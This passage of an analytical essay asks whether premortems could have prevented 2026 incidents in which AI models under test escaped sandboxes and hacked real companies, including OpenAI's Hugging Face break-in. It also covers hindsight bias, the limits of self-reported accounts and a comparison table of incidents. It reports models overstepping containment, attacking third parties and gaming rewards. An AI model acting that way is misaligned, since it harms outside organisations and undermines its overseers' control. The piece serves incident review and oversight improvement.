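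On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Reuters, 2026; Willison, 2026). Meta would not disclose more about what the model did (WUWM, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

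Irregular had also built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. Hexnode, a software vendor, links Irregular to another case, disclosed by OpenAI on August 4, in which a model attacked a real website. Several competitors therefore relied on the same supplier's settings.

The Meta case prompted US Senator Blunt Rochester to call for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose such incidents (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

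### Would a premortem have caught these failures?

A premortem prevents a failure only if somebody names it, the team picks it out from the other items on the list, and someone with authority acts. In a premortem, someone at OpenAI would probably have written that the agents escaped, and someone at Anthropic that the contractor had left internet access on, but naming these failures would not have been enough to prevent them.

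OpenAI's staff had identified sycophancy as a risk without a premortem. The failure came later, when nobody tested for it and managers overruled the remaining doubts. A premortem on that release would have helped only if listing a risk could have triggered a test or a delay.

The case for a premortem is strongest at OpenAI in June 2026. One team had already seen the message board, but the leaders who would later handle the July incident did not know what it meant. An hour-long premortem might have brought the team and those leaders together to discuss it. A team asked to imagine that the test had gone wrong and explain how might also have wondered what a very persistent agent does with a task it can't finish. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198.

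In Anthropic's cases, someone could plausibly have foreseen an open internet connection, but a checklist with the line "confirm that the test machine is offline" would have caught it more reliably. Only a less obvious failure, such as a model that explains away the evidence in front of it, required imagination to foresee.

Hindsight bias makes these judgements suspect. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three forms: people misremember what they predicted, see the outcome as inevitable, and believe they personally could have foreseen it. The bias is stronger when people have a better story to explain the outcome.

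In hindsight, the signs in May, June and early July seem to lead straight to the Hugging Face break-in, and the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents them that way. But on June 27, staff had one alert to judge, probably among many others. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The decision to continue looks careless if there were two, but most competent engineers might have made it if there were two hundred.

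Of OpenAI's two accounts of August 26, the technical report says early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and the shorter post says they "should have". The first claim is plainly true. To justify the second, OpenAI would have to show that a sensible person would have responded earlier with only the information available at the time.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was in use in late August, after staff had spent weeks studying this behaviour. The result is good evidence that monitoring can catch a repeat of the incident, but weaker evidence that it can catch a kind of failure that staff haven't anticipated.

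Hindsight is still useful for making new plans. Roese and Vohs give the example of a tumour that is clear on a recent X-ray. A doctor should use that X-ray to treat the patient, but not to judge whether an earlier doctor should have seen the tumour on an older one. Similarly, checking a contractor's internet settings is sensible now, whether or not anyone should have thought of it in April.

One way to reduce the bias is for reviewers to spend a few minutes explaining how a company with the same alerts in June might have had no incident in July. If they find that easy, the alerts were weaker warnings than they now appear.

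A company could also check the claim by giving the documents that existed in June 2026 to people who had not heard of the incident and running a premortem with them. It would record whether they named the failure and how many other failures they ranked above it. Few people in the industry would qualify by now, but an AI model would if its training data ended before July and it had no internet access. The experiment would show whether the failure could have been named in advance, but not whether OpenAI's managers would have stopped the test.

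### What self-reported cases leave out

Most of these accounts come from the organisations responsible. In all three cases where a company gave more than one account, the first was more favourable to the company. OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o left out the testers' doubts. Its first post on Hugging Face credited its own security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the signs in May and June. Anthropic first played down its models' misalignment. Early accounts are bound to be incomplete, and both companies deserve credit for publishing the corrections. Meta's case rests on a single short statement, which should be given less weight.

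Independent review has supplied only part of the missing information. METR concentrated on the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. Its review did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or planned to fix the problems, and did not include checking the company's report. METR therefore can't confirm who noticed what, or whether the response was adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where stated. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four cases, initially for eight weeks and with wide access to records and staff.

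Nobody has compared companies that hold premortems with companies that don't, or incidents that had a failure plan with similar ones that lacked one. The number of known cases also depends partly on which developers looked for them. Anthropic found its first three because it searched, and a developer that never searched would have none to report.

Incidents that a company handles well are the least likely to become public. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. Outsiders learned of this from the August 31 post, which was mainly about the break-ins. Other companies may have many such cases, which would be the best evidence that early detection and a prepared response work.

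The table leaves out Google's case, which became public only in September.

| Incident | Foreseen in writing? | Who noticed, and when? | Response ready? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, but no launch test measured it | Testers had doubts beforehand; OpenAI recognised the problem two days after the full release | An older version was available; whether a written plan existed is not public | Behaviour problems can block a launch |
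| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly: the sandbox was meant to prevent unauthorised connections | An OpenAI team saw early signs in May; Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI linked it to its models after nine days | A general plan existed, but its rules for escalation and stopping were unclear | Wider monitoring, clearer authority and a 30-minute pause rule |
| Anthropic, four cases, from January 2026 | Partly: earlier reports described milder forms | Anthropic, after up to seven months | It stopped tests the day its search began; whether a written plan existed is not public | A monitor that stops tests, and rules for outside testers |
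| AISI, July 2026 | Unclear | Its security team, within three days | Staff contained it in about an hour; whether they followed a written plan is unclear | It cut off access to the models and announced further action |
| Meta, disclosed August 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
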